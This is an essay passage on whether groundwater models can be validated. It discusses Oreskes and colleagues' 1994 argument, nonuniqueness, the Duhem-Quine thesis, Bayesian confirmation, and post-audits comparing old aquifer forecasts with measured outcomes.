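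The 1994 paper says that "often there is no way to know" that errors have cancelled. The qualifier "often" is accurate because a modeller can expose the cancellation by measuring one of the two quantities separately, though not by looking at the fit.

### Forced empirical adequacy

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science should aim at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that they are right about everything observable, whether or not they are true of what can't be observed. Oreskes and colleagues borrow the term and write that a calibrated model is empirically adequate, but that its adequacy is "forced", because modellers adjusted the model to match the data and will have to adjust it again when more data come in.

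This is generous to calibrated models, because van Fraassen's standard covers all observable events, including future ones and ones that nobody observes. Matching past measurements from sixteen wells does not meet that standard. But the word "forced" is important, because a match means little if the modeller could have produced one whatever the measurements had been.

*Groundwater modeling fantasies* (Voss, 2011) describes an extreme case. A doctoral student modeling a regional aquifer drew a circle around nearly every well and let each circle have its own parameters. The model reproduced every measured head. With so many adjustable parameters, it would have reproduced almost any other set of heads equally well, so the fit was no evidence that the parameters were right.

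Voss thought automatic calibration software had turned this into an industry habit, and scorned the idea that models with many parameters are better. Hunt and colleagues defend such models, provided the modeller penalizes implausible rock properties. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Hunt's 70-point model without any penalty is a tidier version of the student's circles, and it did badly. They mainly disagree about whether ordinary practitioners will apply the penalty sensibly, which a test on a synthetic aquifer cannot settle.

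### The Dakota Aquifer and the New Mexico salt

The rival models so far have differed only in their numerical values. Modellers can also disagree about what is happening underground. Bredehoeft (2003) wrote in *From Models to Performance Assessment* that "a wrong or incomplete conceptual model can often be adequately calibrated." The Dakota Aquifer and the bedded salt of New Mexico, two of the cases Konikow and Bredehoeft used in 1992 to show that calibration gives no unique answer, involve disagreements of this kind.

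The Dakota Aquifer is a sandstone under South Dakota. By 1909 drillers had sunk more than a thousand wells into it, and most of them flowed without a pump. For most of a century hydrologists argued about where so much water came from. Bredehoeft, Neuzil and Milly (1983), in *Regional Flow in the Dakota Aquifer*, list four suggestions:

- rain entering the sandstone where it comes to the surface in the Black Hills, in the west of the state
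- water squeezed out of storage as the aquifer compacted
- leakage through the shale and other tight "confining" layers above and below
- water rising from the limestone underneath

They built a series of increasingly detailed models and concluded that leakage was the main source. Before drilling, most of the water entering and leaving the sandstone passed through the confining layers. After drilling, most of the water released from storage came from those layers, not the sandstone.

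When the team tested the shale directly, in boreholes and in the laboratory, its conductivity was between ten and a thousand times lower than their models required. They proposed that the water leaks mainly through fractures, which their tests had apparently missed. As a separate check, they simulated how the moving water would spread sulfate through the system. The result matched the observed sulfate reasonably well, which they took as a reason to be more confident that leakage occurs. Konikow and Neuzil (2007), in *A method to estimate groundwater depletion from confining layers*, also found that the confining layers had lost substantially more water than the aquifer.

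The salt lies at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the Department of Energy planned to bury radioactive waste from weapons production. Engineers had expected salt beds to be dry, but brine, which can corrode the waste drums, seeped into the tunnels and boreholes. In *Permeability and Hydraulic Diffusivity of Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Repository Salt*, McTigue (1993) applied a simple model based on Darcy's law to seepage into 17 boreholes over several years. The model treats salt as an extremely tight aquifer. The National Research Council's *Brine Inflow to Excavations in the Salado* (1996) gives the permeability this model needs as roughly $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-23}$ square metres, points out several inconsistencies in the model, and considers an alternative view of undisturbed salt.

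One rival account is that intact salt is impermeable and the brine comes only from the zone loosened by digging. The difference matters a good deal for a repository, because seepage from the loosened zone will stop once that zone has drained, whereas brine will keep arriving from farther and farther away if the whole bed obeys Darcy's law. A few years of borehole records may not be enough to distinguish seepage that is slowly declining from seepage that will soon stop.

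### The Duhem-Quine thesis

Oreskes and colleagues connect nonuniqueness with the Duhem-Quine thesis, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The thesis starts from a point that Hempel treated as familiar, that a model yields a prediction only together with auxiliary hypotheses. If the prediction fails, we can infer that the model or at least one of the hypotheses is false, but not which. Duhem concluded in 1906 that a physicist can never test a single hypothesis in isolation. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that we can hold any statement "true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere.

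The shale tests in South Dakota fit this pattern well. The leakage model, combined with the assumption that small samples represent the whole layer, predicted a much higher conductivity than the tests showed. Bredehoeft and colleagues could have rejected the model, but they rejected the assumption instead and proposed that the shale was fractured. That was reasonable because conductivity often depends on the scale of measurement. Their proposal could also be tested further, since a pumping test over a large enough area should show the effect of fractures that a small sample misses.

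Duhem also argued that a successful prediction does not prove a theory. In 1850 Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory predicted, and many physicists took this as proof that light is a wave and not a stream of particles. Duhem objected that ruling out one theory establishes another only if there are no other candidates, and that physicists can never be sure they have thought of them all.

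Modellers have the same problem. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, reviewed 59 studies that had used several conceptual models of the same groundwater system. In this approach, the modeller keeps all the models and drops each one when new data contradict it. Ideally, the models would be mutually exclusive and together cover every plausible possibility. Enemark and colleagues cite several authors who consider a complete list impossible in practice, and they found that few of the studies followed existing advice on how to draw one up.

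### From "these data" to "no data"

The 1994 paper says that the *available* data always leave models underdetermined, which is a claim about the data modellers have in hand. It then calls models with the same results "empirically equivalent" and says that we can choose between equivalent models only on grounds other than evidence, such as simplicity, elegance or political preference. That would follow only if the models agreed about everything anyone could observe, so that no data could ever decide between them. The two lake models give the same value for every head but different values for the outflow, so measuring the outflow would provide evidence for choosing between them.

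Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked the general form of this inference in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). They argued that empirical equivalence holds only as of a particular date, because new instruments extend what scientists can observe and scientists keep changing the auxiliary hypotheses they use to derive predictions. So nobody can know that two theories with the same observable consequences today will always have the same ones.

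They also denied that theories with the same observable consequences must be equally well supported. One of their examples is continental drift, which implies that every region once had a different climate and that a region's older rocks are magnetized in a different direction from its recent ones. Magnetic measurements support drift, and through it the claim about climate, although that claim alone implies nothing about magnetism.

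Oreskes and colleagues note that, before geologists accepted plate tectonics, scientists thought land bridges explained the similarities between the animals of Africa and South America as well as continental drift did. This is a good example of two explanations fitting the data available at the time, but surveys of the sea floor later provided strong evidence for drift, so it is a poor example of a question that no data could settle.

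Hunt and colleagues' exercise includes a small case of support that comes from outside a model's predictions. Before adding the flow measurement, they supposed that the students had used one pumping well for a simple test of the rock, and that the test had suggested a conductivity of about 5 metres a day. They set this as the software's preferred value. Using only that preference and the heads, the software reached the same answer from different starting guesses, and its forecast error was 0.98 metres, smaller than any student group's. They did not think this an ideal way to single out a model, and they knew the true conductivity when they chose the number. Still, a value taken from a pumping test is based on evidence, even though it enters the calibration as a preference.

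Laudan and Leplin seem right that when different models fit the same measurements, it does not follow that no data could decide between them. Their reply should reassure a modeller less than a philosopher, though, because it relies on evidence that may arrive eventually, while a regulator has to decide by a certain date using data from existing boreholes.

The hydrologist Keith Beven takes a position in between, which he set out most fully in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (2006). "Equifinality" comes from general systems theory, where it describes systems that reach the same end state from different starting points. In hydrology it means that many sets of parameters, and often several different model structures, reproduce the measured record about equally well. In 1992, Beven and Andrew Binley showed how to look for this by running a model with thousands of randomly chosen parameter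 sets. In such studies, good fits often appear across most of a parameter's range.

Beven doubts that there is one right set of parameters for better data to reveal, though the word "nonuniqueness" can suggest it. Every model simplifies its catchment, and the rainfall and flow records contain errors, so there may be only a collection of acceptable sets. New data can rule out many models, and Beven's own method consists of rejecting those that fail, but on his view we should not expect exactly one to remain.

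The 2019 rerun is consistent with that. One flow measurement gave a single best answer, but Hunt and colleagues call it only "conditionally unique" because it depended on the structure they had chosen, which had the wrong base. They also say that a fuller analysis should explore many parameter sets and sometimes several conceptual models. Measurements are still useful despite equifinality. In this case, the flow measurement ruled out all the bad solutions that the heads had allowed.

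Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, estimated from limited evidence that new data overturn the modeller's basic picture of a site in 20 to 30% of model analyses. In each of these cases, the new data were enough to rule out a conceptual model, but the analyst had been using that model without knowing it was wrong. Bredehoeft advised collecting as much data as is feasible, by every applicable method, and expecting the picture to change.

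## The third premise: agreement with data supports a model but does not prove it

Suppose a modeller predicts the heads in ten new wells exactly. Oreskes and colleagues hold that even this would not verify the model, and they return to the rain example to show why. This time the visitor finds the speaker at home, working on the paper, and concludes that it must be raining. But the speaker may have stayed home in fine weather because the paper seemed important enough.

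The visitor has affirmed the consequent. Given "if p, then q", the truth of q does not establish p, because q may be true for some other reason. This point is logically sound, unlike the paper's claim about closed systems.

Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, uses a medical case to show how a successful prediction can mislead. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis worked at a Vienna hospital where many women died of fever after giving birth, though few died in the clinic run by midwives. When a friend cut a finger during an autopsy and died of a very similar illness, Semmelweis guessed that doctors were carrying matter from corpses to the mothers on their hands. If so, hand-washing should reduce the infections. The doctors washed their hands and the infections fell, but the hypothesis was wrong. Germs caused the fever, and washing worked because it removed them along with the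 matter from the corpses.

Even repeated agreement with data doesn't prove that a model is correct. Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the earth at the centre of the universe, gave accurate predictions for centuries. Oreskes remarked in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models* (1998) that if someone had computerized Ptolemy's system, its users would have had every right to call it validated.

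### Hypothetico-deductive confirmation

Scientists still treat successful predictions as evidence, and science would be hard to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) repeats a joke attributed to the philosopher Morris Cohen, that logic textbooks expose fallacies in the part on deduction and endorse them in the part on induction.

Oreskes and colleagues rely on the hypothetico-deductive account, in which scientists deduce observable consequences from a hypothesis and then check them. In its simplest version, evidence $e$ confirms a hypothesis $h$, given auxiliary hypotheses $k$, if

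$$h \land k \vDash e \quad\text{and}\quad k \nvDash e$$

where $\vDash$ means "entails". The second condition excludes evidence that would follow from the auxiliaries alone. For example, a modeller who fixes the head along a lake as a boundary condition gets no credit when the model reproduces the level of the lake.

This definition counts too much as confirmation. If a model entails today's heads, so does the same model combined with a claim that nobody will drill near the site for the next 10,000 years. Today's heads therefore confirm the combination, although they are no evidence about future drilling. Under this definition, evidence can confirm a hypothesis without confirming everything that follows from it. That is awkward for a regulator, who wants to know about one consequence of the model, the forecast.

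The definition also does not measure how strong the support is. Sprenger (2011) calls the account "purely qualitative". Yet Oreskes and colleagues write that confirmation is a matter of degree, and that more numerous and more varied observations make it more probable that the model's conceptualization is sound. This claim requires probabilities. In their notes, they mention Rudolf Carnap, who held that all inductive logic is a logic of probability, and A. J. Ayer, who championed verification but conceded that empirical statements could only ever be probable. Ayer called this "weak verification", which Oreskes and colleagues consider an oxymoron.

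### Popper's asymmetry

Karl Popper, on whom Konikow and Bredehoeft relied, focused on refutation. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) made the same point about complex computational models in general, and preferred the word "evaluation".

Refuting a theory is less straightforward than in the swan example, because a prediction depends on auxiliary hypotheses as well as on the theory. In 2003 Oreskes gave the example of stellar parallax. If the earth moves around the sun, as Copernicus proposed, the stars should appear to shift slightly between summer and winter. Astronomers looked for the shift and did not find it, and many of them rejected the theory. But they had assumed that the stars were fairly close and that their instruments were good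 enough. The stars are so far away that nobody measured a parallax until the 1830s, and the angle was less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

Oreskes and colleagues accept this difficulty, which is Duhem's point, but insist in a note that Popper's asymmetry survives in principle. How much survives depends on what counts as the model. If the model includes all the parameters and boundary conditions, an incorrectly predicted head does refute it, provided the measurement is right. The modeller can then quickly produce a new, unrefuted model by changing one conductivity. The conceptual model usually stays the same, although mistakes in it can do the most damage to a forecast. In her later essay on climate, Oreskes wrote that calibration can make models "refutation-proof", since modellers revise a failing model instead of rejecting it. In 1994 she and her colleagues reported that they had never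 seen a paper containing the statement "the empirical data invalidate this model."

On the other hand, if any error counts as refutation, models are too easy to refute. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker points out that modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false as a full account of the system, because it contains deliberate simplifications. Even Freyberg's students, who had error-free data, missed the measured heads by a few centimetres or more, and nobody rejects a model for that. Someone has to decide how large an error is too large, and the answer depends on what the model is for.

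### Confirmation with numbers

Bayes's theorem gives a way to measure support. It is

$$P(M\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(D)}$$

where $P(M)$, the prior, is the probability of a model before the data come in, $P(D\mid M)$, the likelihood, is the probability of getting those data if the model is right, and $P(M\mid D)$, the posterior, is the model's probability afterwards.

Suppose hydrologists have two conceptual models of a site, A and B. They also allow for "something else", meaning every account of the site that nobody has proposed. Because all models are false in detail, take "A is right" to mean that A is close enough to the truth for the forecast in question. The hydrologists then measure some heads, which both models predicted well:

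| | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Something else | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.58, which is $P(D)$, and dividing each product by 0.58 gives the posteriors. Both models have become more probable, and "something else" less probable. But A is still exactly twice as probable as B because of nonuniqueness: the heads were equally likely under both models. More data of the same kind would move A's probability towards two thirds and B's towards one third, but no further.

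The example also shows that "confirmed" is ambiguous. It can mean that the evidence raised a hypothesis's probability or that it made the hypothesis probable. Maher (2005) calls the second absolute confirmation, and notes that a single instance cannot in general make a generalization probable. The heads confirm model B in the first sense, but B is still more likely to be wrong than right. A member of the public who read that measurements had "confirmed" B would probably not realize this.

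A forecast can become less probable even when the data support the model behind it. Suppose the waste stays in place if A or "something else" is right, but leaks if B is right. Before the measurements, the probability of no leak was 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8. Afterwards it is 0.62 + 0.07, or 0.69. It fell because the heads supported A but also made B more probable and "something else" much less probable.

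A different kind of measurement can give a model much stronger support. Suppose the hydrologists also measure the outflow, and the result has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under each of the alternatives. If the two kinds of measurement are independent under each hypothesis, A rises to 0.94, B falls to 0.05 and "something else" to 0.01. This is a good reason to want varied tests. Davis and colleagues had argued that testing a model in areas irrelevant to the regulations wastes resources and may lead people to reject an adequate model. Oreskes and colleagues conceded that this may sometimes happen, but replied that success in a variety of tests is important support for the conceptualization. Their reply seems right, because a wrong model may well match the heads but is less likely to match the heads, the outflow and the water chemistry together.

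### The likelihood nobody can calculate

The weakest number in the example is the 0.1 for "something else". To calculate it, the hydrologists would need

$$P(D\mid \text{something else})=\sum_i P(D\mid M_i)\,P(M_i\mid \text{something else})$$

which requires a list of all the models $M_i$ that nobody has thought of, the probability of each, and what each predicts. If they had such a list, they could put those models in the table under their own names. Before 1985, for example, most ozone modellers could not have worked out how well a model with reactions on airborne particles would fit the data, because they were not considering one.

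The choice affects A's final probability. If the heads had a probability of 0.5 under "something else", A would end up at 0.49 instead of 0.62. If they had a probability of 0.9, A would stay at 0.4, and the hydrologists would have learned nothing about it from the measurements.

Running one model thousands of times with different parameters does not test the basic conceptualization that all the runs share. Oreskes describes such collections of climate runs as "variations on a theme", all of which would be wrong if that conceptualization were. Bredehoeft's estimate of how often new data overturn a modeller's basic picture is more useful, since it suggests a rough prior probability that the conceptualization is wrong. But it does not give the likelihood, which is the probability that the model would still agree with the data in that case.

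The 0.9 for model A has to be the probability of these heads under A before anyone adjusted its parameters to match them. Voss's student could have matched almost any set of heads, so no particular set had much probability under the model. A modeller who calibrates first and then enters a high likelihood because the fit is good counts the same data twice.

The comparison between A and B does not depend on "something else", since its likelihood cancels out of the ratio. This lends some support to the claim by Oreskes and colleagues that modellers can legitimately speak only of relative performance, because nothing about performance can be discussed in absolute terms. In the milder Bayesian version, absolute probabilities exist but depend on a number that somebody has to guess.

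### Does the argument prove too much?

Rood's objection also applies to this premise, which is not specific to models of the earth. No experiment proves that germs cause disease, either. Oreskes and colleagues accept the point behind the objection. If the best and worst science are both unprovable, unprovability is no reason to distrust a groundwater model in particular.

Oreskes used similar reasoning when she defended climate science. She wrote that no scientific conclusion can be proven, but that it is no more a "belief" to say that the earth is heating up than to say that continents move or that HIV causes AIDS. The relevant question for citizens was whether there was any reason to think the consensus was mistaken, not whether it might be. A modeller could fairly ask for models to be judged by the same standard.

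The best reply is that a site model contains far more untested assumptions than a physical law does. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* recounts that even de Marsily and colleagues, who defended validation, agreed that a model's parameters and geometry remain uncertain, though they thought it pointless to contest mass balance or Darcy's law. Small doubts about many assumptions add up. If a forecast depends on twenty independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

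The public's understanding of the word "validated" also matters, because people tend to drop a scientist's caveats. Oreskes gives the example of Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the National Weather Service issued two outlooks for the spring flood of 1997, 47.5 feet without further precipitation and 49 feet with it. The town prepared for up to 51 feet. The river reached 54.11 feet, and the flood caused one to two billion dollars in damage. The Weather Service had attached disclaimers, but local officials took the outlooks as facts. Calling a model "validated" invites the same mistake. However, this is only a reason to avoid the word, and it would apply even to an excellent model.

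### From "cannot be proved" to "heuristic"

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that the "primary value of models is heuristic", that is, models are mainly useful for guiding further study. For example, a model can show where more data are most needed or expose discrepancies in another model. But the impossibility of proof does not imply that this is their main use, because people reasonably act on unproved forecasts all the time. The doctors in Vienna were right to wash their hands, although Semmelweis's hypothesis was unproved and turned out to be false.

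A forecast has to be probable enough for the decision at hand. In the example above, the outflow measurement raised the probability of no leak to about 0.95. A one-in-twenty chance of failure might be acceptable to a town choosing where to drill a well but unacceptable at a waste repository. Both decisions depend on the probability and consequences of failure, and neither requires proof. In the climate essay, Oreskes herself called well-supported but unproven conclusions our "best basis for reasoned action", though she was defending a conclusion that did not rest on models alone.

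The heuristic conclusion depends on another premise, that confirmation rarely makes the forecasts people care about probable enough. Oreskes's 2003 paper offers support for this premise. Weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes because the National Weather Service issues about ten million forecasts a year, and modellers have repeatedly adjusted their models after bad ones. Nobody can learn this way from a forecast for 10,000 years from now. Most of the old model forecasts that people later checked had failed, and the complexity paradox means that adding detail makes a model harder to test. These are good reasons to doubt a long-range forecast for a single site, however well the model fits today's data.

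They support a narrower conclusion than the one in *Science*, since they do not apply to a forecast of next summer's water levels. Oreskes also argued that long-range forecasts add nothing to scientific understanding, because nobody can test them. But a regulator wants to make a sound decision, not to advance science. Oreskes granted that forecasts for Yucca Mountain could help with that if high predicted releases led to a better design or stopped the project.

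Oreskes would rather have modellers offer "what if" scenarios, which describe the likely consequences of different choices. She suggested that the Weather Service might have done better at Grand Forks to tell people only to prepare for unprecedented flooding. That is sensible, but it is still a forecast. It is more likely to be right than "49 feet" because it is less specific, and the town would still have needed some reason to believe it.

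## What happened when forecasts were checked years later

Judging whether groundwater forecasts are usually good enough to act on requires evidence of how models have performed, which arguments about logic or open systems cannot provide. That evidence comes from post-audits, which compare old forecasts with what happened. The more informative audits also rerun the old model with the pumping and recharge that actually occurred. If the error disappears, the modeller was wrong about future pumping or recharge; otherwise, something is wrong with the model.

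### Central Arizona, 1965 to 1974

Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, checked a forecast for the Salt River and lower Santa Cruz River basins in central Arizona. The forecast came from a model that T. W. Anderson published in 1968. The model was an electrical network in which voltage represented hydraulic head and current represented the flow of water, so it obeyed the same flow equation as a computer model. Anderson calibrated it to data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to forecast changes in water levels over the next ten years.

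Konikow compared the forecast with the measured changes in 77 wells and found a poor correlation. On average, the forecast decline was 73 feet (22 metres) greater than the real one. The errors also varied a good deal from well to well, with a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres) around that average. Together these give a root mean squared error of

$$\text{RMS}=\sqrt{73^2+47^2}\approx 87\text{ feet}$$

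The average error, or bias, makes up about 70% of the squared error. Even if someone had known the bias in advance and subtracted 73 feet from every forecast decline, the typical error would still have been 47 feet.

The bias arose because Anderson had to assume how much water people would pump between 1965 and 1974, and assumed far too much. Konikow found that this overestimate was large enough to account for the whole average error.

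The wrong pumping figures did not account for the scatter. If they had been the only problem, the forecast should have been worst where the figures were worst, but Konikow found no such correlation. He suspected faults in the model itself, which treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and ignored land subsidence. Subsidence matters because sediment that compacts as the water level drops also releases water.

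Konikow still called this kind of audit "a valuable method of verifying a model". Six years later, he and Bredehoeft argued that hydrologists should stop using the word "verification".

### Four other early audits

Konikow and Bredehoeft had made one of the failed forecasts themselves. In 1973 they calibrated a model of salt in the groundwater along 11 miles of the Arkansas River valley in southeastern Colorado, using measurements from 1971 and 1972. The model indicated that the groundwater would become 2 to 3% saltier each year, or between a fifth and a third saltier over ten years, if farmers kept irrigating as they had been. Konikow and Person (1985) reported in *Assessment of long-term salinity changes in an irrigated stream-aquifer system* that new samples from the winter of 1982 showed no significant net change in salinity since 1972.

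The forecast was wrong because the model was calibrated on data from 1971 and 1972, when the groundwater and the river that supplies the irrigation water both happened to be getting saltier. The model projected this short-term rise as a trend. The few older measurements, which go back to 1895, suggest that the salinity had settled into a long-term balance.

Person and Konikow (1986), in *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model*, then revised the model, adding the movement of salt through the soil above the water table. When they ran it with the 1971–72 river data repeatedly, the average salinity it predicted for 1982 was about 10% too low. When they used the river's actual salinity, the prediction was within 3%. They had revised the model after they knew the outcome, however, which makes this result less impressive. They concluded that calibrating the salt model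 properly would take at least four years of sampling, although one year had been enough to calibrate the water levels, which the model forecast well.

The forecast for the Blue River basin, a heavily irrigated part of southeastern Nebraska, looked much better. The US Geological Survey's *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time* describes an audit by Alley and Emery, who found that water-level declines forecast in 1965 were similar in size to those measured in 1982. But the modeller had greatly underestimated how much water farmers would pump, and had also set the storage coefficient, $S$ in the flow equation, too low. The pumping error made the forecast declines too small, but the storage error offset this by making them larger. Correcting the pumping figures alone would have made the forecast much worse.

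Oreskes and colleagues had warned that two errors in a model can cancel during calibration. At Blue River, the errors cancelled in the forecast itself. A forecast that comes true seventeen years later may therefore be right largely by luck, and the only way to find out is to check the model's inputs as well.

The audit at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory is the closest of these cases to the problem of buried nuclear waste. The laboratory had discharged chemical and radioactive waste water into ponds and wells above a large basalt aquifer since 1952. A 1973 modelling study projected that by 1980 the plumes of chloride and tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) would be at or near the site's southern boundary. Lewis and Goldstein (1982) used eight new wells to check this projection in *Evaluation of a Predictive Ground-Water Solute-Transport Model*. They put the front edges of the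 plumes two to three miles short of the boundary, though the central parts were close to where the model had placed them.

This error was on the safe side and partly deliberate, because the modeller had chosen some worst-case assumptions. Conditions also differed from the study's scenarios. In one scenario, waste disposal continued at 1973 rates and the Big Lost River recharged the aquifer every other year. In fact, the laboratory put more chloride down its disposal well, and the river ran high for three years, then nearly dried up at the site.

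Lewis and Goldstein listed nine possible reasons for the mismatch between the predicted and observed chloride plumes. For example, if water could flow through 12% of the rock rather than the assumed 10%, it would move about 17% more slowly. The waste water might have sunk below the wells because it was denser than the groundwater, or the wells might have been in the wrong places to map the plume. Which reason mattered most could not be determined from the audit, so Duhem's problem applies to audits too.

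The clearest example of a model failing comes from the upper Coachella Valley in California. To forecast the effects of importing Colorado River water and letting it soak into the ground, Swain calibrated a model of the valley to data from 1936 to 1968 and compared it with six more years of measurements. Reichard and Meadows (1992), in *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model*, ran the model for 1979 to 1986 with the actual amounts of imported water and updated pumping estimates. For most of the wells they show, the results were reasonable until 1984. The water agencies then began adding several times as much water as before. Measured levels near the recharge ponds rose by 300 to 400 feet between 1985 and 1987, but the simulated levels rose considerably more.

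Reichard and Meadows tested three explanations. Making the aquifer thicker, to allow for the higher water table, barely helped. Reducing the recharge by 60,000 to 100,000 acre-feet a year helped, but was implausible because gauges had measured the flow into the ponds. Raising the storage coefficient near the ponds from 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.15 worked. A metre of added water, if none of it flows away, raises the head by 50 metres at a coefficient of 0.02 and by 7 to 10 metres at the higher values.

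The old value fitted the years up to 1984 slightly better than the new one did. While the water stayed low, the aquifer near the ponds behaved as if it were partly sealed from above. Later the water rose into up to 400 feet of previously dry sediment, which has far more room for water, so no single value could be right for both periods. Calibrating to the earlier records could not have revealed this, because the water had not yet reached that sediment.

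The model also did badly on salt. The imported water was much saltier than the local groundwater, and the salt reached some wells much sooner than the model indicated. Swain had assumed that the water mixed through the full depth of the aquifer, but the sparse data suggested that it was moving mainly through the top. Reichard and Meadows tried confining the flow to the top fifth and multiplying the conductivity by five, which leaves the heads the same but makes the water move five times as fast. The match improved at several wells, especially the shallow ones near the ponds, though not at every one.

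When Oreskes and colleagues were writing, the evidence came from five post-audits that Mary Anderson and William Woessner had reviewed in *The role of the postaudit in model validation* (1992). Anderson and Woessner concluded that none of the models had made accurate forecasts, and blamed errors in the conceptual models and wrong assumptions about future pumping and recharge.

### Later audits, including some better ones

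The most encouraging recent case is a motorway through the Danish town of Silkeborg, where engineers had to lower a shallow water table by pumping. The design work ran from 2010 to 2013 and construction from 2013 to 2016, according to Denmark's geological survey (GEUS, 2019). Kidmose, Troldborg and Refsgaard (2023), in *Post Audit of Groundwater Model Predictions under Changing Conditions*, found that the amount of water the engineers pumped was close to the original model's forecast.

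They also built two updated versions of the model. For the first, they revised the geology after looking at the slopes that the excavation had exposed. For the second, they used the revised geology and also calibrated the model to the pumping records. The original forecast was good, but these versions showed that the modellers had underestimated its uncertainty. Hunt and colleagues found the same fault when they repeated Freyberg's exercise with a single conductivity.

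Good forecasts can come from models with very poorly known parameters. In one of the versions that Kidmose and colleagues calibrated, the 95% range for the horizontal conductivity of the glacial clay runs from about $5\times10^{-17}$ to $7\times10^{8}$ metres per second. The upper end exceeds the speed of light, so the calibration data contained almost no information about the clay. Presumably the pumping depended mostly on the sands, whose horizontal conductivities the data constrained much better.

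At a military ammunition plant, engineers had used a model to design a system of wells to stop contaminated groundwater from spreading. Andersen and Lu (2003), in *A Post Audit of a Model-Designed Ground Water Extraction System*, checked the results about a year after the system started. The wells contained the water over the whole required area. But water levels had changed less than the model forecast, particularly in the deeper parts of the aquifer, and the audit suggested that the modellers' estimates of the aquifer's properties were wrong by a factor of two to five. The model therefore succeeded if judged by whether the design worked, but not if judged by whether it represented the aquifer correctly.

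*A Postaudit of Groundwater Flow Models* (1996) describes a similar project at a factory, where a row of wells along the site's boundary pumped less water and lowered the water table less than expected. The causes included inefficient wells and an unexpected oily liquid floating on the groundwater, which limited how much water the project could treat.

In 1999, Mark Stewart and Christian Langevin published an audit of a municipal well field in Florida. The long-term forecast had failed badly, though the audit is often grouped with the mixed results. Over 12 years, the water level fell at least twice as far as the model had indicated. The parameters were reasonable, and the model was adequate for short-term effects. The mistake was to simulate 75 days of pumping without rain and treat the result as the worst possible case. This assumed that water levels would settle within days or weeks, but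 the levels kept falling slowly for years.

A model of the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota predicted that 98 to 99% of the water pumped from it would be leakage from the aquifer above. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* puts the share at 33%, with at least as much flowing in sideways through the Sundre aquifer itself. The audit still considers the model good, given the data available when it was built.

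The forecasts that served their purpose, at Silkeborg and the ammunition plant, covered only a few years, and the people who used them controlled the pumping. That fits the idea that some systems are more open than others. But two cases are weak evidence, and the factory wells show that short forecasts for engineered systems can also go wrong.

### Three causes of failure

In 1992 Konikow and Bredehoeft attributed the errors of groundwater models to conceptual deficiencies, numerical errors and inadequate parameter estimates. The audits show little sign of numerical errors. Lewis and Goldstein, for instance, saw no indication that errors in their model's approximate solution of the equations were large enough to explain the mismatch in Idaho. Wrong assumptions about the future, however, appear repeatedly. The table lists the problems the auditors found or suspected.

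| Site | Future inputs | Parameters | Conceptual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Arizona | Too much pumping | | Suspected: flat model, no subsidence |
| Arkansas River valley | Salinity of the river | | No salt movement above the water table |
| Blue River | Too little pumping | Storage too low | Too little water drawn from streams |
| Idaho laboratory | Waste disposal, river recharge | Suspected: porosity and others | Suspected: no vertical flow |
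| Coachella Valley | Wetter years than assumed | Storage too low | Full mixing with depth |
| Ammunition plant | | Wrong by a factor of two to five | |
| Florida well field | Pumping rates, in part | | Levels settle within weeks |
| Sundre aquifer | | | Wrong main source of water |

The assumed future inputs were wrong in six of the eight cases, but they were never the only problem. Perfect knowledge of future pumping and rainfall would still have left substantial errors in most of these places, and would have made the Blue River forecast worse. Some caution is needed about the last column, because every model simplifies and an auditor who looks for a conceptual fault can usually find one.

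Errors in parameters are also hard to separate from errors in concepts. In the Coachella Valley, Reichard and Meadows corrected the simulated water levels by changing one parameter, but it had to change because the aquifer had gone from partly sealed to open, which Swain's conceptual model did not allow for. *Valid Now. Valid Later?*, a conference paper, describes the same problem in several regional models in Texas. They worked well during calibration but gave unrealistic results once the simulated demands on the aquifers exceeded any on record.

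The premise about open systems explains some of the three causes better than others. It best explains wrong future inputs, since nobody in 1964 could have measured how much water Arizonans would pump in 1974. It also covers missing processes, such as subsidence, because it implies that nobody can show that a model includes everything relevant. Wrong parameters need a different explanation, because an experimenter can get the conductivity of sand wrong even in a laboratory column. In an aquifer, parameters are usually wrong because measurements are few and many sets of values fit them.

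The premise, though, implies only that nobody could rule out these failures beforehand, not that they would happen. It would be equally true if every forecast in the table had come within a foot of the measured level. A regulator needs to know how often forecasts fail and how large the errors are, and only a record of past forecasts can help with that.

A modeller can avoid blame for wrong inputs by making the forecast conditional. The Arkansas Valley forecast, for example, explicitly described what would happen if irrigation practices stayed the same. An auditor can test a conditional forecast fairly by rerunning the model with the actual inputs. But a town deciding whether to drill needs to know what will happen, so it still has to judge how likely the condition is.

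### How often models fail, and which ones get audited

*The conceptualization model problem* gives a figure of 20 to 30% for how often new data overturn a conceptual model, which is the closest thing to an overall failure rate. Bredehoeft called such cases "surprises". They are a narrower kind of failure than a bad forecast, which can also come from wrong inputs. At Blue River, for example, the forecast relied on badly wrong pumping figures, but an auditor could correct those without giving up the conceptual model of the aquifer.

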